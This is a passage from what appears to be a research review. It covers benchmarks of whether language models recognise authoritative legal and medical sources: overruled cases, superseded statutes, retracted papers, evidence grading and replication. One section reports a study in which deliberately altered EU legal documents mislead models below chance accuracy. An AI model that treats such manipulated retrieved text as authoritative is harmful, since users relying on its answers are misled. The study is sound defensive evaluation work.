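| 1 | Some of the expected sources, but with others that do not support the answer or with a needed citation missing |
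| 0 | Nothing, or nothing that supports the answer |

The legal tools averaged 76% on authoritativeness, ChatGPT 70% and the lawyers 68%, according to Scott, in *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*. On the scale used, an answer that relied on superseded law could get 2 points, or 67%, the same as one that cited a sound decision from a lower court. An answer with the right statute and one irrelevant case could get only 1 point. The averages therefore don't show how often the legal tools, ChatGPT or the lawyers relied on superseded law.

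Each question also included an instruction on where to look, such as "Search California primary law to answer this question", which gave away part of the answer. The tools still made mistakes. One question asked about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker", which in context meant a seller of securities. The lawyers cited the right part of California's Corporations Code and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some answered as if the question were about real estate. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average, although ChatGPT's did not fall.

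These results do not establish that the tools judge authority better than lawyers do. The graders compared each response with a list of expected citations, so a short answer could lose points for leaving some out. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers' brevity lowered their scores. All the lawyers came from one firm, and the largest research services did not take part. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and some that had signed up for legal research in Vals AI's earlier study chose not to join this one. Vals AI does not appear to have published a later round.

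ChatGPT outscored the legal tools on authoritativeness in only one category, questions that needed the latest information. It searches the open web by default, while legal products often search only their own databases. One such question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer, written as of March 2025, listed three states. Colorado's repeal took effect on July 1, and Vals AI collected the responses that month. ChatGPT correctly found that only two of the laws were still in effect, but it cited an article and no statutes.

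### Statutes and commentary

That response raises the question of whether models prefer a statute to an article or press release about it. No published test appears to isolate this preference. Schuster and colleagues' method of varying the source while keeping the content fixed would work here. Researchers could give a model a statute and a law firm's summary that state the same rule, and record which one it cites. They could then make the two disagree about a deadline and see which one the model follows.

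The closest evidence concerns whether models cite the right statute at all. In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, Liao (2026) gave four models 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar examinations. The models had to reason step by step, and they usually cited statutes although the prompt did not ask for citations. Liao compared these citations with the provision that governs each question, taken from two commercial answer books and an official database.

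Models often chose the correct option without citing the governing provision. In criminal law, this happened in 24% to 42% of responses, depending on the model. In another 15% to 22%, the model cited that provision but chose the wrong option. In civil law, correct answers without the governing provision were even more common, at 33% to 63% of responses. Some of these included no citation, but many cited only other provisions. The wrong citations looked plausible because they were in the proper format and often pointed to a nearby article of the same code.

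Liao then added a sentence telling the models they could leave out an article number if they were unsure of it. In three of the four models, the share of civil-law responses with an article citation fell from 71–90% to about 5%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The models evidently did not need to write the citations to choose an answer. A high exam score is therefore weak evidence that a model knows which law supports its answer.

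The test may exaggerate the problem somewhat. A legal question can have more than one relevant provision, and the scoring counted a reasonable alternative as a miss. Multiple-choice questions also let a model eliminate options without finding the governing rule. The models included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, which are far behind the best current models.

### Recognizing an overruled case

Editors at commercial citators read later decisions and record how each one treated an earlier case. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2025) tested whether four models could do part of this work. They gave the models the passage in which a later court discussed an earlier case and asked how the court had treated it. The labels for the 239 citations came from a legal scholar's 2018 review that found many errors in commercial citators.

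Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on five broad labels, with 79.1% correct, and GPT-5 mini did best on the detailed labels, with 67.7%. But "limited or distinguished" was an acceptable broad label for 156 of the 239 citations. This label applies, for example, when a court declines to apply a precedent because the facts differ. A program that always gave this label would have scored 65%, only 14 points below the best model.

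For someone deciding whether to rely on a case, the most important label is "invalidated", which covers overruled and reversed decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 21 of the 30 invalidated cases (70%), and when it called a case invalidated, it was right 84% of the time. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 52% to 83%. Even the low end would be useful for a first check, but at 70% a lawyer who relied on the model alone would miss nearly a third of the invalidated cases.

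*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested models on whole opinions instead of selected passages. It used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision expressly overruled the earlier one. Half of the later opinions were longer than 17,600 words. Each model had three tasks: name the case or cases that the opinion overruled, confirm that it overruled a named case, and reject the false statement that the earlier case had overruled the later one. In the second and third tasks, the model could answer "true", "false" or "unknown".

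| Model | Names the overruled case | Confirms the overruling | Rejects the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores on the first task but failed in different ways on the second. GPT-5 wrongly answered that 55 of the overrulings had not happened, while Gemini answered "unknown" 131 times. For a lawyer, "unknown" is safer than a wrong answer that a case still stands. In the first task, models sometimes named only one of several overruled cases. One answer about *Payne v. Tennessee*, for example, named only one of the two precedents that the decision overruled.

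Zhang and colleagues conclude that models rely on shallow logic, because they do well when the dates alone rule out an answer. The third task is weak support for this because the correct answer was always "false". Qwen3 almost never answered "true" in the second or third task, so it would have done well on the third even without considering the dates. Its score of 2% on the first task is also surprising for a capable model given the relevant opinion. Problems with input length or answer format might explain part of that result.

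GPT-5 did worse on older cases. It named the overruled case in 82% of pairs when the later decision dated from 1954 or after, 54% when it dated from 1882 to 1953, and 35% when it dated from before 1882. The oldest group had only 17 pairs, but the other two were large enough to suggest a real difference between them.

Both studies gave the model the later decision. A lawyer usually starts with the older case and has to find out whether any later court has overruled it, so a real search could fail before the model reached the step these studies tested.

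### Choosing the version of a statute

A statute in force today may not apply to earlier events. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the date of the relevant events generally determines which version of a law applies. If a legislature changes a rule on accidents in 2025, a court will usually decide a claim about a 2024 accident under the old version. Exceptions include new rules that fill a gap or give someone better protection.

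A model can apply a rule that an amendment has replaced, or apply a new rule to old facts. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) call the first error staleness and the second recency bias, and they wrote 312 questions about German statutes to test for both. Web search helps with staleness but could worsen recency bias, because most pages describe current law. They also tried having software work out the date of the facts and give the model only the version of the law that applied then. They conclude that a legal AI system should treat the date as a strict condition and not leave the model to weigh it against other considerations.

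The size of the problem probably varies between legal systems and sets of questions. *NitiBench+* (2026), which covers 17 areas of Thai law, reports a modest effect from supplying the right version. Giving models any legal text at all mattered more, but added only 0.8 to 2.4 points. Supplying the right version may have had little effect partly because many amendments don't change the answer to a particular question. *LexKairos* (2026) tests separately whether models can tell when a version took effect and which version governs a case.

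### EU acts that repeal and amend each other

The European Union keeps an official record of how its legal acts affect one another. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) used this record in *Sycophants in the Courtroom* to build LEGAL-LINK-EU, a set of 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of acts. The questions cover seven ways one act can affect another: repealing it, repealing it implicitly, making it obsolete, correcting it, completing it, extending its validity or extending its application. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, and GPT-5 Mini scored its drafts while the researchers refined the instructions.

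Seven models answered the questions with no documents, with the correct documents and with altered ones. The altered documents pointed to a wrong answer by changing dates, the scope of a rule or the relation between two acts. The prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading material. Each question had four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Altered documents |
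|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral 3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

The correct documents helped every model, and Gemini answered almost every question correctly with them. Models with the right texts can therefore work out most of these relations, at least in multiple-choice form. With the altered documents, the accuracy of six of the seven models fell below chance. Altering only some of the text caused much of this drop. With a fifth of the passages altered, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy was about 36%.

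Molfetta and colleagues interpret this as excessive trust in anything that looks official, and call it citation sycophancy. But a model that receives an altered EU regulation can check the text only against its memory, which was right 44% to 71% of the time for these models. A lawyer with a doctored copy of an obscure regulation would probably also get the answer wrong. Trusting the supplied text would be a clearer mistake if the documents contained evidence of the alteration, such as two contradictory dates on the same page.

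The study also reports that larger models are worse at resisting misleading documents, but the evidence is uneven. Llama 3.1 8B did best and the two GPT-OSS models did worst, but the Llama and GPT-OSS models differ in much more than size. Within the Qwen3 family, the larger model resisted slightly better, and the two GPT-OSS models differed by only 0.3 points even though one is six times the size of the other. Larger models did lose more accuracy when the documents changed from correct to altered, partly because they had made better use of the correct ones.

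The comparison with medicine is also mixed, so it does not establish that models are generally easier to mislead about law. On medical exam questions with altered background material, the two GPT-OSS models still got more than half right, far better than in law, and Gemini did slightly better than in law. The other four models did worse in medicine.

### Checking documents against an incomplete record

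Software can help a model check whether a source is still in force by supplying a record of which documents have replaced which. These records often have gaps, because official lists lag behind new amendments and automated tools miss some of the links. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, November 2026) tested whether LLM judges would notice a replacement missing from the record.

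They used technical standards for the internet, known as RFCs, as a stand-in for law. New RFCs often replace older ones, and the publisher's index lists every replacement, so the study had a reliable answer key. RFC 2821, for example, defined the main protocol for sending email from 2001 until RFC 5321 replaced it in 2008. Each question asked which document specified something on a given date, and the judge had to check an answer that cited one document. There were four kinds of item, shown here with illustrative dates:

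- *Fault:* an answer for 2010 cites RFC 2821. This is wrong, because RFC 5321 had replaced it.
- *Control:* an answer for 2010 cites RFC 5321, which is right.
- *Date control:* an answer for 2005 cites RFC 2821. This is also right, because the replacement did not exist yet.
- *Decoy:* an answer cites an older document that a newer one has updated but not replaced, such as RFC 6810, which RFC 8210 updates. This is right because the older document is still in force.

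The date controls and decoys show when a judge catches faults for bad reasons. A judge that rejects every old document will catch the faults but also reject the date controls. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults but also rejected 43 of 48 date controls. A judge that rejects a document whenever a newer one on the same subject exists will accept the date controls but reject the decoys. The four judges in the main test accepted nearly all the date controls.

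The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The abstracts they received did not state that one document had replaced the other, so the judges had to infer it. A fault counted as caught only if the judge's answer stated that another document had replaced the cited one.

With a complete record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, but a simple lookup would have caught all of them. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so for 24 of the faults it described the outdated document as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught, depending on what it received with the two texts.

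| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record marked as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Gemini could recognize 23 of the replacements from the texts, but it caught only one when the record omitted them. In two cases, Gemini accepted the outdated citation even though the newer document's title described the old one as now "Historic". The judges usually passed these answers without comment. All four judges also caught fewer faults when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements, although 12 of the 24 faults were the same in both tests.

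The wording "no replacement recorded" hardly helped, although it is true even when the record has a gap. This matters in law because an empty register entry may mean only that nobody has updated it. Marking the record as unverified and giving the warning each worked much better for three of the judges. For Claude, which had lost fewer catches, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

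The remedy also led the judges to mistake updates for replacements again. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 8 of the 48 decoys with no record, none with the authoritative record and 10 with the unverified note. The figures for Gemini were 6, 0 and 4. Shah and colleagues suggest that the judges had switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, instead of weighing the two. That may be right, but the false alarms are not strong evidence for it. The record was correct about every decoy, but a judge with new information that the record had gaps had no way to tell which entries were reliable.

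It is also unclear why the judges deferred to the record. Nothing in the original prompt suggested that the record might be incomplete, so trusting it was defensible. When the researchers added an option to report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults, which suggests that it had often detected the problem but had no suitable way to report it. The other judges rarely or never used the option.

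The results may not carry over directly to law. A replacement RFC often repeats its predecessor's title and much of its abstract, which makes it easy to recognize. When the titles differed, Claude caught only 7 of 15 replacements from the texts, and Gemma caught 2. An amendment to a contract or regulation may look nothing like the original and may change only one clause, and the test did not cover such amendments.

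### When the right authority is missing

A model may also have no suitable source for a question. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) asked 21 models to supply legal citations from memory. All scored below 7 out of 100 on finding or completing citations, and on these tasks most gave a misleading answer more than 94% of the time. Telling the models to abstain when unsure made some invent fewer citations, but it did not help them find the right ones.

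*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026) tested what models do when the right option is missing from a list. The test used 5,314 passages from American court opinions. In each passage, a court cites a case and summarizes its holding (what the case decided). Demir removed the summary and asked models to pick it from five options or answer that none of them fit. In 1,670 items, a similar holding from another case replaced the correct one, so "none" was the right answer.

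The study compared six ordinary language models with four *decision models*, which write no text and instead return a probability for each option.

| Model | Picks a holding when none is correct | Answers "none" when a correct holding is present |
|---|---|---|
| *Decision models* | | |
| Jev 1.14 | 30% | 26% |
| d1-ultra | 41% | 10% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | 57% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 61% | 10% |
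| *Ordinary language models* | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 62% | 7% |
| Mistral Small | 65% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86% | 2% |

Most of the models tended to choose a wrong holding rather than none. Jev made this mistake least often, but it also rejected about a quarter of the correct holdings. The models are mostly small and cheap, and the ordinary ones ran at a low reasoning setting or had no such setting, so the strongest models might do better.

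The test mainly measures support, because the model must match a citation to its holding. It does not cover whether the cited case lacks authority for other reasons. The holding of an overruled case could still be the correct answer, so a model with a perfect score might go on to rely on that case.

Demir also tried combining models by accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed. On the 3,720 items used for this comparison, wrong choices fell from 18.4% to 9.4%. The share of items sent to a person unnecessarily, because a correct holding was in fact present, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the relative cost of the two errors:

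cost = *k* × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

Here *k* is the number of unnecessary reviews that count as much as one wrong citation. With *k* = 1, the errors from Gemini alone are equivalent to 21.4 unnecessary reviews per 100 items, and those from the combination to 22.1. With *k* = 5, the figures are 95.0 and 59.7. The combination does better once *k* passes about 1.1, and a wrong citation in a court filing is surely worse than a few minutes of checking. The exact threshold would change with the share of missing holdings, which was set at 31% in this test.

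## Tests against standards of evidence in medicine and science

In medicine, expert panels read all the relevant studies on a question, record a conclusion and grade how certain they are of it, though no body has a supreme court's power to decide which study controls. Researchers can give a model the same studies and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. They can also test whether a model can identify what happened to a study after publication, such as a retraction or a failed replication.

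### Matching the conclusions of systematic reviews

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, built a benchmark called MedEvidence from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an international organization whose volunteers appraise medical research. Annotators turned the reviews' conclusions into 284 questions, each asking how an outcome with one treatment compares with the same outcome with another. The model receives the studies behind the conclusion, in full where the text is free and otherwise as abstracts. It picks one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. An answer counts as correct if it matches the review's conclusion.

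The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, got 62% right, and GPT-4.1 got 60%. Eight of the other models gave a valid answer to fewer than 60% of the questions, so their low scores are partly due to formatting.

Polzak and colleagues conclude that all the models lack scientific skepticism toward low-quality findings. They inferred this because accuracy rose with the certainty that the reviewers had assigned to the evidence under GRADE, and with the share of studies that, read alone, led to the review's answer. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the studies led to that answer and 41% when none did. A skilled reviewer, by contrast, can reject what a set of weak studies appears to show.

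For example, every model wrongly answered a question about pupils and staff who had been in contact with a COVID-19 case at school. The question was whether the rate of any PCR-confirmed infection differs between daily testing and ten days of isolation, and the only source was one trial. DeepSeek V3 cited a rate ratio of 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.22) and answered "no difference". The reviewers' answer was "uncertain effect", because many staff test results were missing and the confidence intervals were wide.

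The interval that DeepSeek V3 cited shows why the two answers differ. It is compatible with anything from a 25% cut in infections to a 22% rise under daily testing, so the trial did not establish that the policies were equivalent. DeepSeek V3 also made the simpler mistake of citing figures for only infections with symptoms, which don't support an answer about all infections. A model could avoid that mistake without any skill at weighing evidence.

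The two general patterns are less convincing than this example. Polzak and colleagues decided whether a study agreed with the review by having DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that study alone. A model that gets the right answer from each study separately will usually get it from all of them together, whether or not it is skeptical. If DeepSeek V3 got the wrong answer from every study, it may have misread them.

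The scoring also penalizes some skepticism. If Cochrane's reviewers wrote that a treatment "may reduce" an outcome, the correct answer was "lower", and a model that judged the evidence too weak to tell was marked wrong. On a question about drainage after surgery, DeepSeek V3 treated two trials as conflicting and answered "uncertain effect". The reviewers had pooled the trials and found no difference, so the model was too doubtful. No second team of experts took the test, so it is unclear how often qualified reviewers would disagree with Cochrane about weak evidence. Still, every model did poorly on questions whose answer was "uncertain effect", as would be expected if they accept findings too readily.

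Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence when the models were told how to weigh studies. In a second version of the test, the prompt told the model to act as a Cochrane author and assign each study an evidence level from a standard table before answering. The five weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. The table ranks studies mainly by design, and most of the sources were randomized trials, so it could do little to separate sound trials from weak ones.

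Nobody appears to have published a full rerun of MedEvidence on newer models. The closest study is *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026), which gave altered versions of 203 MedEvidence questions to nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers replaced the treatment in both the question and the trial reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an ordinary object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas.

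The models mostly answered as if the substitute were a real treatment. One called a SIM card odd but suggested that the term might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. Even with a prompt to be skeptical, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was more than 13 percentage points higher, on average, for the substitutes than for the real treatments.

These results are little evidence of how models weigh weak studies, because only the name of the treatment was changed in the trials. The questions also began with words like "Given these studies", so a model could have been reporting the trials' results without endorsing them. But a careful assistant would at least have mentioned the mustard gas. The models in Omar and colleagues' study were similarly prone to accepting false advice in hospital notes.

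### Retracted papers

Retraction is an easier test in one respect, because the journal has already made the judgment and the model only has to remember it or look it up. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested memory alone by running three open models offline. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) covers nine free online tools. *AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers three chatbots' answers about stem-cell research.

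| Models | Retracted papers | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three open models, offline | 161 that had drawn wide public attention | Say whether the paper has been retracted | Recognized 12% to 18% |
| Nine free online tools | The 10 most cited and 5 recent ones | Five tasks, from a topic overview to the reason for the retraction | The best tool, ChatGPT 5, did all five correctly for 8 of 15 papers |
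| ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 | 93 on stem cells | Name the study that reached a given conclusion | ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted papers |

These figures can't be ranked against each other. For example, each question behind the 74 answers described the conclusion of a retracted paper and asked which study had reached it, so naming that paper was correct. The error was naming it without a warning, which ChatGPT did in 27 or 28 of the 74 answers (the paper reports both 46 and 47 warnings). Grok 3 used retracted papers in 69 answers and gave a warning in 32. DeepSeek-V3 used only one retracted paper, but it made up references in 82 of its 93 answers.

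The score of 8 out of 15 comes from a much stricter test. A single mistake across five tasks meant failure, and the raters marked an answer wrong if it called a paper "heavily criticized" without saying that the journal had retracted it.

Thelwall's test asked one direct question about retracted papers that the models had a good chance of having read about, but they classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. Many replies cited the lack of any sign of retraction in the title and abstract, which suggests that the models were relying on that text rather than memory. All three models identified the same 14 papers as retracted, when fewer than one would be expected by chance, so they did recall some cases. But the reasons they gave were often wrong. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, which is not a reason given in the journal's notice.

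Thelwall also checked for false alarms with 34,070 sound papers. Given the full texts, the models wrongly called a paper retracted in 55 of about 49,000 usable replies, or 0.11%. Almost half of all the replies contained no usable answer and are left out of that rate. Given only titles and abstracts, as in the test of retracted papers, the models made this mistake in 28 of about 49,000 replies, or 0.06%.

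That rate is very low, but journals also retract very few papers. Suppose one paper in 1,000 has been retracted. Out of 100,000 papers, a model with these error rates would flag about 15 of the 100 retracted ones and about 57 sound ones. Only about one flag in five would be correct, so a model's memory is of little use for screening a reading list.

Looking up a paper should help a model a great deal in spotting a retraction. Three papers in Thelwall's sound set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and when given the full text, the models reported the retraction in eight of nine replies. But an online tool may not search the right place. Of the nine free tools, none of the three built for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) handled any paper correctly on all five tasks. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools rely on databases that rarely add new retraction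 notices.

None of the three studies tested the same model on the same papers with and without search, so they cannot show how much search improves on the model's memory. The online tests also date from 2025, and the products have changed since.

### Grading the quality of evidence

Other studies ask models to grade evidence directly. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested GPT-5 on questions drawn from 8,533 Cochrane abstracts, without giving it any documents. GPT-5 matched the review's answer 68% of the time, but it matched the review's five-level grade for the quality of the evidence only 39% of the time. When the review had found too little evidence to answer, GPT-5 said so in 37% of cases. It answered correctly for 59% of the least cited reviews and 79% of the most cited, so it recalled prominent research better.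 Some of the errors were mistakes in the answer key, which GPT-4o wrote. A manual check of 100 items found 86 fully consistent with the abstracts.

The same study examined ratings, from 1 to 5, of American Heart Association recommendations. The ratings were in roughly the right order but close together. Recommendations based on several randomized trials averaged just over 4.1, and those based on limited data or expert opinion averaged 3.6 to 3.8. A reader who saw only a rating in the lower range would think the evidence was fairly good.

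*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) reports that open models were right about 22% of the time when grading the evidence for single-sentence clinical claims on a four-level scale, slightly worse than guessing. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations was right 47% of the time. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain information about the strength of evidence that does not appear in their answers.

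This conclusion has two problems. First, about 96% of the graded claims came from a database of trial reports, and the grade depended on an automated score for each trial's risk of bias. The models saw only one sentence about the findings and nothing about how the investigators ran the trial, so an expert could hardly have graded the claims either. Second, nearly half of the test claims were graded "low", so a program that always answered "low" would have scored 49%, more than the classifier. The classifier did find a real signal by a measure that does not depend on the mix of grades, but most of that signal was in the wording of the claims.

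Grading is more realistic when the model has the whole paper. Cochrane reviewers judge randomized trials with RoB 2, a tool that covers five sources of bias, including faulty randomization and departures from the planned treatment. They answer a series of questions about each source of bias, and fixed rules turn the answers into a rating. In *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025), a model proposes the answers with supporting passages, and a person corrects them.

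A model can get these ratings right for poor reasons. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) compared the evidence that ten models retrieved with a reference set. When models retrieved little of the expected evidence, they still judged correctly 51% to 72% of the time. When they judged wrongly, they had often retrieved much of the expected evidence. The first result may partly reflect easy guesses or other passages that supported the judgment equally well. Even so, agreement with reviewers is not enough to show that a model has appraised the trial.

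Agreement also depends on the reviewers. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 models appraised papers on microbes and cancer about as well as experts, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano marked papers down because it misread terms for research methods. The experts came from several specialties and had different habits of appraisal, so matching them is a fairly loose standard.

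The largest exercise of this kind is *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026), a system that has graded 4,347 medical papers, most of them randomized trials. Software collects each paper with its registration, its protocol and any retraction notice. Language models extract facts from these documents and link each fact to a passage. The system then scores the paper on eight dimensions, such as statistical power and selective reporting, grades it from A to F, and decides whether to use it as evidence.

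For example, SPRINT, an influential trial of blood pressure targets, received an A. The registry showed that the investigators had registered it on September 20, 2010, before it began on October 1, and the outcomes in the published paper matched the planned ones. A model with only the published paper could not have checked either point against the registry.

28% of the papers received an A or B. The system excluded 53% from use as evidence. One serious fault can rule out a paper whatever its grade, so the excluded papers included 72 of the 280 with an A.

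Vowels and Cummins acknowledge that nobody has yet compared these grades or exclusions with expert judgments. They tested only the extracted facts, which matched experts' labels for 221 of 242 items in trial protocols and 294 of 370 in published results. The grades also seem to depend on which documents are available. Only 4% of papers from before 2000 received a C or better, compared with 71% of those from 2020 onward. Trials have probably improved, but older ones also have fewer registrations and protocols for the software to find.

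The high exclusion rate needs checking because models asked to look for faults tend to report them. In a follow-up test, Thelwall asked the three offline models whether published articles contained clear errors in their methods. Depending on the model and the journal, they reported errors in 58% to nearly 100% of the articles, but a manual check of 30 articles found only two plausible cases. When a model finds fault with almost every article, its judgments don't help a reader choose between two studies.

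### Preprints and replication

Researchers have largely not tested whether models give a preprint less weight than a replicated finding. No published experiment appears to present the same finding as a preprint, a peer-reviewed article and a replicated result, and then measure how the model's answer changes, though Schuster and colleagues' method would suit such a test. This matters especially for search agents, because *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) warns that software for retrieving evidence often ranks papers by relevance and overlooks their rigor.

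In a related study, *Enabling Inclusive Systematic Reviews*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can tell which preprints will reach a leading journal. They had GPT-4o score preprints about heart disease for qualities such as originality and depth, and compared 385 that had appeared in leading journals with 698 that no journal had published. A prediction model using only GPT-4o's scores reached an AUROC of 0.69, which means that, given one preprint from each group, it would rank the published one higher 69% of the time.

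That is better than chance, but the comparison was easier than a real one because it left out preprints published in lesser journals. GPT-4o may also have seen some of the published versions in training. Publication in a leading journal also does not prove that a finding is true.

A model should not discount preprints too heavily either. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 77% of preprints on medRxiv, a server for medical research, were published in a journal within two years. More than 80% of those kept a consistent sample size, main result and interpretation between preprint and publication. A model can therefore learn more about a paper from its methods than from its status as a preprint.

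Replication offers a better test because its result does not depend on reputation. The accuracy of human forecasters is one standard for comparison. In *Replication Markets* (2020), researchers traded contracts that paid out based on whether a finding replicated, and the final prices correctly predicted the result for 73% of 104 studies.

A study's *p*-value, which measures how surprising its data would be if there were no effect, may predict replication even better. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) forecasts replication from the *p*-value alone, and its forecasts had a lower average squared error than the markets' did. In experimental economics, a finding with a *p*-value of 0.05, the usual cutoff for publishing a result as significant, had only a one-in-four chance of replicating. A language model should have to beat these forecasts before anyone claims it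 can judge replicability.

There appears to be no large test in which a language model reads a paper and predicts whether it will replicate. The studies that come closest measure something else:

- Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had models play the participants in 14 experiments and checked whether the original effect appeared. The best F1 score was 77%. Nine of the 14 findings had replicated, so if F1 was calculated for those, always predicting success would have scored 78%.
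- Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, let people trade alongside software agents on 30 replications. The mixed markets mostly did as well as the agents alone or better. But the agents were not language models. They worked from 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and its journal.
- Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had a language model reanalyze the original data from 180 studies. It reached the original conclusion in 80% of the 169 cases where it produced a usable estimate.

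The reanalysis shows that a model can check some of the work behind a paper, which few readers have time to do. But a result can hold up in reanalysis and still fail to replicate with new participants, because the original sample may have produced it by chance.

### Grading when asked and discounting unprompted

People who ask a chatbot about a treatment seldom ask it to grade the studies behind its answer, so the model has to identify weak studies and give them less weight without being told to.

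*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested these two abilities separately. A single trial often produces several papers, such as a main report and a later analysis of the same patients. Reviewers following Cochrane's handbook link such papers and count them as one study. A model that counts them separately overstates the independent support for a claim, even though each paper is genuine and contains something new.

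One set of documents concerned the claim that the drug erenumab reduces how often people get migraines. The model started with the main report of the STRIVE trial. In one task, it also saw a later analysis of STRIVE and the report of a different trial, ARISE, and had to say which of the two was independent. In another, it saw only one of these two papers alongside the main report, judged the combined evidence, and recorded whether the new paper was independent corroboration.

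GPT-5.5 correctly picked ARISE in all ten attempts at the first task. In the second task, it counted the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts. It did the same with papers on asthma and kidney disease. But it treated an exact copy of a document as a duplicate every time.

GPT-5.5's lapse was also fairly specific. Without being told to look for problems, it set aside positive results from the wrong kind of patient and recognized results that challenged the claim. It may also have applied the term "independent corroboration" to any separate publication. When Krishna and colleagues told it to combine evidence by trial, its error rate on two further sets of papers fell from four in five to zero, and it still gave credit to the independent trials. The same instruction did not help two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B. The main result comes from only three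 sets of papers, so it shows that the gap exists but not how common it is.

Free online tools show a similar gap with retracted papers. Claude handled 7 of 15 papers correctly across all tasks, second only to ChatGPT 5, but its topic overviews included the retracted paper without a warning in 6 of the 15 cases. Microsoft Copilot completed all the tasks for only 4 papers, but its overviews made this error in only 2 cases. Copilot was not necessarily better at recognizing retractions, because a tool also avoids the error if it never finds the retracted paper. Thelwall also cites a 2025 study suggesting that open models might never take retractions into account when answering questions to which the retracted papers are relevant.

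Asking for a grade in the prompt is therefore worth trying, but it did not fix the models' poor results on MedEvidence. The instruction that worked for GPT-5.5 was narrower. It described one mistake and how to avoid it, and the input included the trials' registration numbers. A search agent would have to find those numbers itself, and many web pages that report a trial's results omit them.

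## Audits of what deployed assistants cite

In most of the earlier tests, researchers chose the documents the model saw. Public assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini find their own documents on the live web. Auditors ask these assistants questions and record the links in the answers. This shows what users receive, but auditors usually can't see which other pages the assistant could have cited.

### Search results and the model's choices

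A poor source reaches the reader in two steps: the search engine offers the page, and the model chooses to cite it. For an assistant that cites only pages it has retrieved:

share of answers citing the source = share in which search offers it × share of those in which the model cites it

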